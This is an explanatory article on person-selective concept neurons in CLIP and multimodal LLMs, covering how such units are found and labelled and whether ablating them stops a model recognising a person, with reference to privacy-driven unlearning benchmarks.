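# Concept neurons in vision-language models, and whether removing them stops a model from recognising a person

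## What concept neurons are, and what it means to stop recognition of a person

A concept neuron is a single unit in a neural network that responds to one concept in several forms, such as photographs, drawings and written words. A person neuron is a concept neuron that responds most strongly to one person and to things associated with that person. Researchers have found such units in vision-language models, which are networks trained on images together with text. This finding suggests an easy way to make a model stop recognising somebody, which is to find that person's unit and switch it off without changing the rest of the network.

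Whether removing a concept neuron stops a model from recognising a person depends on how much the model relies on that neuron to recognise that person. It also depends on what recognition means, because a model that no longer names a woman may still match two photographs of her, or give her profession when shown a picture of her face.

### Cells that respond to one person

The idea that the brain has dedicated cells for each familiar person is older than the evidence for it. Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic neurons". Around 1969, the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT an invented story about a neurosurgeon who discovers cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears from behind, upside down or in caricature. The surgeon removes all several thousand of these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of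 a Philip Roth novel, which cures his obsession with his mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. "Grandmother cell" became a common name for the idea, used mostly as a joke or a straw man. The rival view is a distributed code, in which many cells each carry a little of the information and no single cell represents a person.

Lettvin's story describes an ablation experiment, which means switching units off and measuring what changes. The surgeon in the story had to remove thousands of cells.

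Evidence came from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed eight patients about 90 pictures per session and recorded from 993 units in and around the hippocampus. (A "unit" is one cell, or a few cells that the electrode cannot tell apart.) Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a responsive unit reacted on average to fewer than 3% of the pictures. The researchers tested whether a threshold on a unit's firing could separate all pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures. They scored the separation from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and called a unit invariant if this score was higher than its scores for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one units were invariant, 38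 of them for a person.

The best known of these cells, with a score of 1.00, responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all to the other 80, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the written words "Halle Berry", and Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. The response to her name is the most striking, because written words share no visual features with a face. Only eight of the 132 responsive units reacted to both a person and the person's name.

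In a later paper, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues reserve the term "concept cell" for units that respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to its written name. In their recordings, 86 of 314 picture-selective units qualified, so most of the cells that responded to only one picture did not respond to its name.

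These findings do not imply that the brain has one cell per person, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly denied that it does. Their argument is partly about probability. A half-hour session covers only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows. If each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers would almost never find it, but they did so repeatedly, so each cell probably responds to several things. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. More than one cell probably responds to each person, too, because an electrode samples a few dozen cells out of many millions and would be extremely unlikely to land on the only one for Jennifer Aniston.

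Kudrow and Aniston are linked by a television series, but other cells seem to group people by looks. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They also ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces, and used its activations to draw a map on which similar-looking faces lie close together. They found 155 cells selective for identity, of which 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, about two and a half on average. The 53 might also respond to people outside the 50 tested. For 42 of the 102, all the celebrities the cell responded to lay in one region of the map and shared features such as skin tone or eye shape. If artificial networks have units like these 42, switching one off would affect a whole group of similar faces but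 remove only part of what identifies each one.

Recording a cell's response to a person does not show that recognition depends on the cell either, which is what an ablation tests. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of this brain region on both sides do not generally have trouble perceiving images. This is loose evidence, because perceiving an image demands less than naming the celebrity in it, but it is a good reason not to infer what a unit does from what it responds to.

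### Where the units sit in a vision-language model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors, and an image and somebody else's caption get dissimilar ones. If f(x) is the vector for image x and g(t) the vector for text t, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

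s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

CLIP does not combine picture and text anywhere else, so it cannot write a name. To use it for naming, someone has to supply a list of candidates ("a photo of Halle Berry", "a photo of Julia Roberts" and so on), compute the score for each, and take the highest. The result depends on the list as well as the model, since a longer list gives more chances for error.

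CLIP's developers ran this test on some 8,000 celebrity photographs. Their best version chose the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 candidates, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000, where guessing would give 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%. A smaller version, RN50x4, in which OpenAI later described concept neurons, scored 52.8%, 38.1% and 37.3%. Commercial celebrity recognisers of the time did better, but the result was notable because nobody had trained CLIP for the task. It had learned to link faces with names from captions on the internet. The developers expected later models to need progressively fewer pictures per person. These figures are for 2021 models, and they are useful today as evidence that the ability to name people arose as a by-product of training, before anyone had thought about how to remove it.

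A unit in an artificial network is one scalar activation. In the versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, such as RN50x4, a unit is a channel, meaning one learned filter whose output the network computes at every position in the image. In the versions with a transformer encoder, the units of interest are the hidden values in the MLP blocks, the small two-layer networks that follow the attention step in each layer. OpenAI announced that some of CLIP's units respond to photographs, drawings and written words alike, and compared them to the Halle Berry cell. One of these units responds to Spider-Man, a spider and the word "spider".

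In the same announcement, the researchers reported that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they searched for a San Francisco unit and did not find one. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many units, or in some more complicated arrangement. If this anecdotal finding about a city also holds for people, a model can recognise someone without having a unit for that person.

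A multimodal LLM, unlike CLIP, produces text. In the most common design an image passes through three parts:

1. An image encoder, often one from a CLIP-type model, produces a vector for each patch of the image.
2. A projector, which is a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence, and generates the answer piece by piece.

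LLaVA-1.5, an open model that recurs throughout the research on this subject, has this design and takes its image encoder from CLIP.

All three parts contain units, and the effect of an edit depends on which part it changes. Everything the model does with pictures depends on the image encoder, so setting a unit there to zero can affect naming, description and face matching together. It cannot change the answer to a typed question such as "Which films has Halle Berry made?", because typed text doesn't pass through the image encoder. Setting a unit in the language model to zero can also affect answers to typed questions, but it leaves the image encoder's vectors unchanged, including any information they contain about the face.

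### What an edit is supposed to achieve

Privacy law is one reason to want such an edit. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure of their personal data, and California's consumer privacy act has a comparable provision. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) cite both as grounds for removing an individual from a trained model. How far the GDPR applies to a network's weights is a separate legal question. The obvious way to comply would be to retrain the model without the person's data, but in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) call this computationally prohibitive and add that nobody could be sure of having excluded all the data. These problems have led to interest in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so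 that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest.

Some developers also train or instruct their assistants not to identify real people from their faces, since otherwise anyone with a phone could identify a stranger on the street. This restricts only what the model outputs, so it may not satisfy an erasure request, which applies to the information the developer holds even if the model never reveals it.

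"Recognition" of a person can mean four things. The first is naming, which means producing or choosing the right name for the person in an image. The second is answering questions about the person. A model may give the right profession for a face without the name appearing, or give it in reply to a typed name with no image. The third is face matching, which means telling whether two images show the same person. This requires no name and, in principle, no earlier exposure to the person, just as people can often match two photographs of a stranger. The fourth is the presence of information about the person in the model's activations, which someone with access to them can read using a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose, whatever the model outputs.

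An edit can remove one of these abilities without removing the others. Sun and colleagues separately tested recall of facts, identification, linking two observations of one person, and reconstruction from clues. They found that suppressing the facts often left the other abilities intact. Their tests assume an adversary who can only question the model, so they do not examine its activations.

Editing a model to stop it recognising a person can have three different results. In the weakest, the model no longer gives the person's name when asked "Who is this?", or no longer picks it from a list. This is quick to check, but it shows very little about how the model will answer a different question.

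A much stronger result is that no question can lead the model to the person's identity, whatever its wording and whether it uses another photograph, a typed description or a chain of hints. One successful question would refute this, but testing can't confirm it because the possible questions are endless. A long run of failures only makes it more plausible.

The strongest result is that the model's representations no longer contain the person's identity, so a probe cannot find it. However, if the encoder is good at faces, a probe can learn to pick out almost any face. Given enough labelled photographs, it could even pick out a person who never appeared in the encoder's training data. A fair standard is therefore that the probe should do no better on the edited model than on a model that never learned the person.

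*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related distinction between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the outputs, and warns that removal guarantees nothing about the outputs. For example, a model that has lost all information about a politician can still read the name on her lapel badge.

### Celebrities and invented people

To test this, researchers need people whom the model already recognises. They have used celebrities, whom the model learned in pretraining (the long first stage of training on web data), and fictitious people, whom the researchers add by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

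MLLMU-Bench is the standard test with fictitious people. Liu and colleagues took 500 artificial faces from an image generator, had GPT-4o write a profile for each, and fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on the faces and profiles for three epochs (passes through the data). They then chose 5%, 10% or 15% of the 500 at random as the people to forget, and divided the evaluation into four sets.

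| Set | Who is in it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forget Set | 25, 50 or 75 of the invented people | Whether the model has lost what it learned about them |
| Test Set | The same people, with new poses and reworded questions | Whether the loss extends beyond the original images and wording |
| Retain Set | The remaining invented people | Whether knowledge of them survives |
| Real Celebrity Set | 153 public figures | Whether knowledge from pretraining survives |

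Each person has 14 questions, half with an image and half in text only, on facts such as birthplace and occupation. In the fill-in-the-blank questions, the prompt supplies the name and the model completes the rest. A good score on the Forget Set is therefore mainly evidence about facts, and only weak evidence about naming or face matching. The celebrities are only a control, and no one tries to remove them, so a method can rank first without removing any real person.

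MLLMU-Bench remains in use, both in *SIEVE* (2026), which suppresses selected attention values, and in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which removes units outright. It is unclear whether its results carry over to real people, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *PULSE* (2025) objected that such benchmarks cover only knowledge from fine-tuning, and instead targeted celebrities whom the model already knew well. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the two cases on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In both models, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining decayed much more slowly. The proposed explanation is that a model learns about a real person over extensive training and in combination with much other useful knowledge, which makes what it learned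 harder to remove cleanly. That seems plausible, though the results show only the difference in speed.

Using invented people has one great advantage: researchers still have the model from before it learned about them. Sun and colleagues, who made up 60 people, report that Qwen3-VL-4B answered 10.48% of the fact questions about five of them correctly before fine-tuning and 98.57% afterwards. A perfect edit should bring the score back to roughly 10%, and a score of zero would mean that the model had learned to avoid right answers. Nobody has that reference point for a celebrity, because it would require a second model pretrained without her.

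The difference matters even more for methods that work on single units. CLIP's concept neurons arose in pretraining, from a huge number of captioned images. There is no reason to expect that three epochs of training on a small set of questions will produce a dedicated unit for an invented person. If pruning fails on such a person, there may have been no unit to prune, so the failure would not show that pruning fails on Halle Berry. Success on an invented person would be no more reliable as evidence, because any intervention can easily destroy fine-tuned knowledge. Many people who might file an erasure request are neither famous nor invented. They have a handful of photographs online, which may have been in the pretraining data, and the model may have learned to recognise them only weakly.

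## Finding the units for a person in an image encoder

Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) found CLIP's concept neurons mostly by looking at them one at a time. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they studied the last convolutional layer in the image encoders of four CLIP models. They did most of their detailed work on RN50x4, where that layer has about 2,560 units. They started with a unit and worked out what it responded to, which was sometimes a person, rather than starting with a person and searching for that person's unit.

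### From a unit to a label

Researchers first run a large collection of images through the encoder, record a unit's activation on each, and look at the images that activate it most strongly. If these all show the same man, the unit may be a person neuron, but it may also be responding to something else the pictures share, such as a lectern or a flag.

Feature visualisation does not need a collection of images. A program computes how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. The result is a synthetic image that activates the unit very strongly. For a unit that responds to Jesus Christ, the synthetic image showed a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary.

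Concept neurons are awkward subjects for this technique. A unit that responds to a face, a logo and a written name has several very different kinds of strong input, and a single optimised image tends to jumble them or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They trained a linear probe on a lower layer to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs, and added a term to the quantity that the program maximises. If g(x) is the lower layer's activations for image x, f is the rest of the network up to the unit, and w is the probe's weights, the program maximises

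f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The added term favours lower-layer activations that both fit the theme and raise the unit's activation. The team had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models, and could not say why.

In the last quick check, the researchers rendered English words as images, fed them to the image encoder, and listed the words that activated the unit most. This tests whether a unit that responds to a person's face also responds to their name.

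A unit that responds to a written name may be responding to its spelling, though, and not to the person. Goh and colleagues found an "-ing" unit whose activation depended roughly on how many letters separated a string from "-ing". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes units in CLIP's transformer encoders that respond to the shapes of text and not to its meaning. If a unit fires for "Trump", it is worth checking "tramp" and "trumpet" as well.

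Labels can also be too general. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) examined 512 units in the last layer of a smaller CLIP encoder and found that MILAN, an older automatic labeller, had described 168 of them only as "text". The newer method could often find the specific word that activated the unit. A unit for somebody's name could easily be labelled "text" and missed.

Goh and colleagues used these checks to classify a sample of 50 units from the layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%. These were the researchers' own judgements, and "interpretable" covers units for seasons, colours, art styles, emotions and much else, so the 76% is not the share of units that stand for people.

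### The Trump neuron

The quick checks concentrate on what activates a unit most, so they can miss what its weaker activations represent. Weaker activations are far more common and can have a different meaning. Goh and colleagues saw this in a unit that responds to Ghana and neighbouring countries. It fired most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium strength it seemed to respond mostly to the ethnicity of people in the picture.

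They therefore studied a few units, including one for Donald Trump, across the whole range of activation, from most negative to most positive. They divided this range into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images from each. So few images fall in the extreme intervals that they had to check millions to fill them. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit.

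The team labelled about 650 images in this way for the Trump neuron. They measured its activation in standard deviations from zero, based on the spread of its activations across the dataset. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. This category is broader than pictures of Trump himself, since the unit also responds to his slogans, "Make America Great Again" hats, and effigies and caricatures of him. Its most negative activations came from images such as rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr. and the video game *Fortnite*.

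In a second experiment, the researchers chose 11 public figures and searched the web for pictures of each giving a speech at a microphone. They discarded pictures without a clear view of the face and recorded the median activation for each person. Using the same kind of scene for everyone was a sensible control because it makes the setting a less likely explanation for differences in activation. Trump produced the strongest response, and people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker ones. Goh and colleagues compare a person neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

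Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. Which people get a unit seems to depend partly on chance, and partly on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well.

Their main caveat is that the vast majority of people whom CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. The model represents them with a combination of units, often ones for related things. For example, the Trump neuron's weaker response to Pence is part of how the model represents Pence. The team found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but the neuron they found for the television series *Friends* fires for her. For most people, then, a search can at best find a list of units that each contribute to the representation.

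Goh and colleagues also had a way to make such a list. Near its output, CLIP's score for an image and a caption is approximately

score ≈ xᵀWy / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x holds the activations of the units in the last layer, y is the caption's vector, and W is a fixed matrix. (This ignores where things are in the image.) For a given caption, Wy contains one number per unit, which is the weight that the unit's activation has in the score. The caption "a photo of Mike Pence" would thus give a ranking of the units that count towards his name.

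The examples OpenAI worked out this way are emotions, not people. "Jealous", for instance, broke down into a "success" unit plus a "grumpy" unit. To check the approximation, the researchers artificially raised the top unit's activation on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. Some concepts were harder to break down. OpenAI reported that it had found no unit for San Francisco, and that the city did not seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city" either.

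### When the unit fires, and when it does not

The 90% figure for the Trump neuron is the share of strongly activating images that have to do with Trump, which we can call the unit's purity. Somebody who wants to stop recognition needs to know its coverage, meaning the share of images of Trump that make it fire. Goh and colleagues point out that their plots across activation levels show purity but not coverage, because pictures of a rare subject that fail to activate the unit are lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

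The two can be far apart. Suppose 1,000 images in a collection of a million show a certain actress, and we count a unit as firing when its activation passes a threshold.

| Threshold | Images on which the unit fires | Of these, images of the actress | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 95 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Low | 5,000 | 900 | 18% | 90% |

At the high threshold, the unit is active on only 95 of the 1,000 pictures of her, so switching it off would probably change little for the other 905. Anyone who inspected the top 100 images would still call it an excellent person neuron. At the low threshold, the unit is active on most of her pictures, but also on 4,100 pictures of other things, which an edit could disturb.

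Purity and coverage are usually called precision and recall, but usage varies. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the two names because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, rather than the activity as a prediction of the label. The paper is also the best guide to which scores can be trusted. It took units with known labels and damaged those labels in two ways: deleting half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and adding false positive labels until there were twice as many positives, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

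Purity never fell when the concept was made too broad. Every picture of Halle Berry is also a picture of a woman, so a Halle Berry neuron would score at least as well under the label "woman". Coverage often failed to fall when the concept was made too narrow. Only five of the 18 scores tested passed both tests. One of them is intersection over union, which divides the number of images where the unit fires and the person appears by the number where at least one of the two is true. The invented unit scores 95/1,005, or 9.5%, at the high threshold and 900/5,100, or 17.6%, at the low one, so it is a poor match for the actress at both.

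The area under the ROC curve (AUC) did not pass. AUC is the probability that a random picture of the person activates the unit more than a random other picture. The Jennifer Aniston cell got 1.00 on this kind of score. AUC overstates how selective a unit is when pictures of the person are rare. With an AUC of 0.99 and a million images, a picture of the actress would still rank below about 10,000 pictures of other things on average.

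Coverage is also hard to estimate for a rare person. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on the error that depends only on n, the number of test images that contain the concept. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

If somebody appears in one of every 1,000 images, a test set of 50,000 contains 50 pictures of her. The bound at 95% confidence is then 19 percentage points, and it falls to about four with 1,000 pictures. The practical solution is to collect pictures of the person deliberately, as Goh and colleagues did with a search engine. They warn that such pictures may not be representative. Clear photographs of politicians at microphones are probably easier to recognise than most.

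### Units in a transformer encoder

It is fairly easy to see how the units in RN50x4's last convolutional layer affect the output, but harder in CLIP's transformer encoders. The transformer keeps a vector for each patch of the image, and one for an extra "class token" that collects information about the whole image. Each layer adds to these vectors. At the end, a matrix P turns the class token's vector into CLIP's vector for the image.

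A unit in an MLP block has a fixed output vector w and adds pᵢw to the running vector of patch i, where pᵢ is its activation on that patch. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, looked for the best way to measure how this affects the output. They found that the direct contribution, which goes straight from the unit to the class token and through P, was negligible. Replacing the unit's activation with its average measures its total effect, but this is also a poor guide because other parts of the network compensate for the change.

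They settled on the second-order effect, which is the contribution that reaches the output through later attention heads. An attention head copies information from the patches to the class token. Head h gives patch i a weight aᵢʰ, and transforms what it copies with a fixed matrix Wʰ. Adding up all patches and all heads in later layers gives the second-order effect for image I:

φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(I) aᵢʰ(I) · PWʰw

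In each term, pᵢaᵢʰ is a number that depends on the image, and PWʰw is a vector that does not. If there were only one head, the image would affect only how far the unit pushes the output along a fixed line, but with many heads the direction could also vary from image to image.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direction of a unit's second-order effect varies little enough between images to ignore for their purposes. They tested ViT-B-32, a CLIP encoder with 12 layers, on classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of mostly objects and animals. When they replaced every unit's second-order effect in a layer with its average, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. Accuracy hardly changed when they then replaced each unit's effect with a rank-1 approximation, x(I)r + b, in which r and b are fixed vectors and only the number x(I) depends on the image.

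In layer 9, the best single direction accounts for 48.2% of the variation in a unit's second-order effect. This is far more than the 11.0% for the total effect, but it leaves out about half. The omitted half makes little difference to telling a sled from a cutting board, but it could matter more for telling one actress from another, which the experiment did not test.

The effects are also sparse. When the researchers replaced a unit's effect with its average value everywhere except on the images where the effect was large, accuracy stayed about the same. When they replaced it only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy dropped substantially. They conclude that each unit's effect is significant for less than 2% of images. This is not necessarily very selective, since 2% of ImageNet is equivalent to about 20 of its 1,000 classes.

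The direction r lies in the same space as CLIP's caption vectors, so we can compare it directly with the vector for "a photo of Halle Berry" and rank all the units by how well they match, without any pictures of her. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with the names of ImageNet classes. They took the 200 best-matching units from layers 8 to 10 and averaged the maps of where in the picture each one fired to outline the object. The outlines were right for 78.1% of pixels, slightly better than earlier methods. The ranking therefore does find relevant units, but since the method used 200 of them per object, we shouldn't expect a single unit to be enough for a person.

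### Units that respond to several things

The same method can describe a unit in words by approximating r as a weighted sum of a few caption vectors. The descriptions show that many units are polysemantic. One unit in layer 9 matched captions about a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, as well as the single words "yacht" and "motorhome".

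Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether such overlaps affect how CLIP classifies images. They looked for words that shared units with a chosen wrong label, then used an image generator to make pictures that included the things those words name. CLIP mistook about 23% of the dog pictures for deer, compared with 0.3% when the researchers picked the units at random. For the other pairs of animals and vehicles they tried, theVLM gave the chosen wrong label 5% to 8% of the time.

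Goh and colleagues noticed that polysemantic units in RN50x4 often responded to unrelated concepts with similar spellings. One unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. If a person's strongest unit is like this, switching it off would also remove its response to unrelated concepts, such as a city or a country.

A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, each a combination of several units, and can fit in more concepts than it has units. If that is right, single units are the wrong thing to look for. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives this as the reason for using sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the directions.

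A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation vector v as a sum of a few of them. *From What to How* (2025) writes this as

v = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + e

where the numbers a₁, a₂ … are the strengths of the features, b is a constant vector, and e is the error, meaning whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training makes e small while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The hope is that each direction will then stand for one concept, such as one person.

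*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is the most direct comparison of such features with a CLIP encoder's own units. The researchers scored each unit or feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, as measured with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. In a user study, 71 people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and their choices matched the score 79% of the time. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best sparse autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when there were as many features as units, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many.

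The gap is huge, but there are reasons to discount it here. The "original units" in this comparison are coordinates of the class token's running vector, so the result does not show that the MLP units Gandelsman and colleagues studied, or convolutional channels like the Trump neuron, are equally bad. The score is also higher when a feature's images look alike. A feature that fires on a few nearly identical photographs can get a perfect score, while a true concept neuron, whose strongest images can look very different from one another, would probably score lower. The score is based only on images that activate the feature, so it is closer to purity than to coverage.

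The error term, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, is a further problem for anyone who wants to remove a person from the encoder. With at most 20 active features per image, the autoencoder reproduced 66.8% of the variation in the activations. Allowing 50 raised this to 74.9%, and allowing only one, which gave the cleanest features, cut it to 31.3%. If the error term contains information about a face, a search through the features cannot find it.

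The researchers also trained these autoencoders on ImageNet, which has no classes for individual people, so a feature for a particular actress is unlikely to emerge, although one might from a collection with enough pictures of her. More recently, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) argued that knowing what a feature means isn't enough, and scored features from several CLIP encoders on how much they depend on context. Sparse autoencoder features seem a better place to look than arbitrary coordinates, but the published comparisons cover concepts like koalas and pencils, and no one has yet shown that these features isolate people better than the best person neurons do.

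### How stable the labels are

Nobody can inspect thousands of units or features by hand, so most labels now come from software. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a widely used example, has a CLIP model score every image in a test collection against every word in a list. It also records the target unit's average activation on each image, and picks the word whose scores best match those activations. An older method, Network Dissection (NetDissect), compares the parts of an image where a unit fires with hand-drawn outlines of objects.

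Yan and colleagues tested whether these methods would give a unit the same label if the test collection had been slightly different. They resampled the collection, typically 100 times, by drawing images from it at random with replacement, and relabelled every unit each time. The table shows how often, on average, a unit received its most frequent label.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
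| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

With CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16, almost half of the runs gave a unit a label other than its usual one, and it took about six labels on average to cover 90% of the runs. Neither method is reliably better than the other. The models tested are ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP encoders, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The numbers also weight all disagreements equally, although a change from "slogan" to "signage" hardly matters. It is more worrying that another unit's label moved between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles" as the number of test images grew from 100 to 50,000.

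A stable label can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues guarantee that a set of labels will contain the right one, but they assume that the right one is among the candidates. A list of ordinary words does not include most people's names, so a perfect Halle Berry neuron might be labelled "actress" in every run.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, try to avoid relying on a fixed list of labels. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another label, and this repeats for ten rounds. In one case this replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting", and on average about a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from the standard lists. They tested it on image classifiers and on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, but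 not on CLIP. The method could find a person neuron only if the image generator could draw that person. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that scores based on generated images tend to favour labels that are too narrow, so "Halle Berry" might score highest for a unit that responds to many actresses.

Anyone handling an erasure request can avoid much of this trouble, because they already know the name and only need to find the unit. They can measure every unit on pictures of the person and on pictures of other people, then choose the one that best separates the two groups. But with 2,560 units to choose from, some will look good by luck. Extending Yan and colleagues' reasoning from many candidate labels to many candidate units increases the margin of error for coverage on 50 pictures from 19 points to 34. Testing the chosen unit on 50 new pictures brings it back to 19. The new pictures should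 include drawings and the written name, and the comparison group should include people who look like the person or have worked with them, since a person neuron is most likely to fire by mistake on those people.

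## Finding the units for a person or concept in a model that answers questions

A multimodal LLM writes a person's name itself, whereas CLIP can only choose among names it is given. Researchers can therefore start from the moment when the LLM is about to write "Halle" and work backwards to the units that made that word likely. They also have more places to look than in CLIP. The model may recognise the face in its image encoder or only later, inside the language model, and some units may do nothing except turn an identity into a written name.

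### Between the image and the name

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. LLaVA-1.5 adds the converted patches of the picture as image tokens. As in CLIP's transformer encoders, each token has its own running vector, and only attention moves information between tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so it can name somebody in a photograph only if attention moves information about the face from the image tokens to the last token.

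Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured the layers at which information about a picture's subject moves from the image tokens to later tokens. They collected 15,395 pictures of well-known subjects, 63.6% of them celebrities, and kept those whose subjects a model could name. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, named 925. They then ran the model on two pictures and, at one chosen layer, replaced the first picture's image tokens with the second's. When they did this at any layer up to 14, the model named the subject of the second picture. For example, a model that has processed a photograph of LeBron James for 13 layers still answers "Spotify" if the image tokens are replaced with those of the company's logo at layer 14. Around layer 20 the answers abruptly switched to the subject of the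 first picture, so by then the information needed to name it had already reached the later tokens.

In another experiment, the researchers froze the image tokens at an early layer, so later layers could read them but not change them. With the tokens frozen from the start, one version of LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer model, still named almost half of the subjects it had recognised, and another version with a different image encoder named over 30%. The encoder and projector had already supplied enough information to identify those subjects. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more layers of processing to do as well.

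Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, trained a probe at every layer of five models to tell which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed. In three LLaVA-type models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well throughout. These classes are not people, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a search that works at one depth in LLaVA will work at the same depth in other models.

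Findings differ somewhat even for LLaVA. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) places an important transfer in the first attention layer, mostly from the last few dozen of the 576 image tokens. Its evidence is how strongly the model attends to those tokens, but a model can attend to tokens early without its answer depending on them. Cohen and colleagues' swaps are better evidence for naming, because they changed the tokens and checked the answer.

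Most searches for units focus on the language model's MLP blocks. *V-SEAM* (2025) gives some support for this choice. In the models it examined, the critical attention layers mainly picked up cues such as "woman" and "ski", while the MLP layers directly influenced the final answer.

### Working backwards from a word

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) developed one of the first methods for finding such units. The model they studied combined an image encoder, BEIT, trained without text, and a language model, GPT-J, trained without images. Only the linear projector between the two was trained on images with captions. The words closest to the projector's output matched the image no better than words closest to random vectors, so the translation from image to words had to happen inside GPT-J.

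Their method has five steps:

1. Show the model an image, let it write a caption, and take the first noun, such as "horse". Just before the model writes this word, it gives it a score called a logit, y. A higher logit makes the word more likely.
2. Record the value z of every MLP unit while the model processes the image.
3. Compute the gradient ∂y/∂z for every unit, which is how fast the logit would change if the unit's value changed slightly.
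4. Multiply the two to get the unit's attribution score, g = z · ∂y/∂z, and rank the units by it.
5. Decode the top units. Multiplying a unit's fixed output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score words gives a list of the words that the unit makes more likely.

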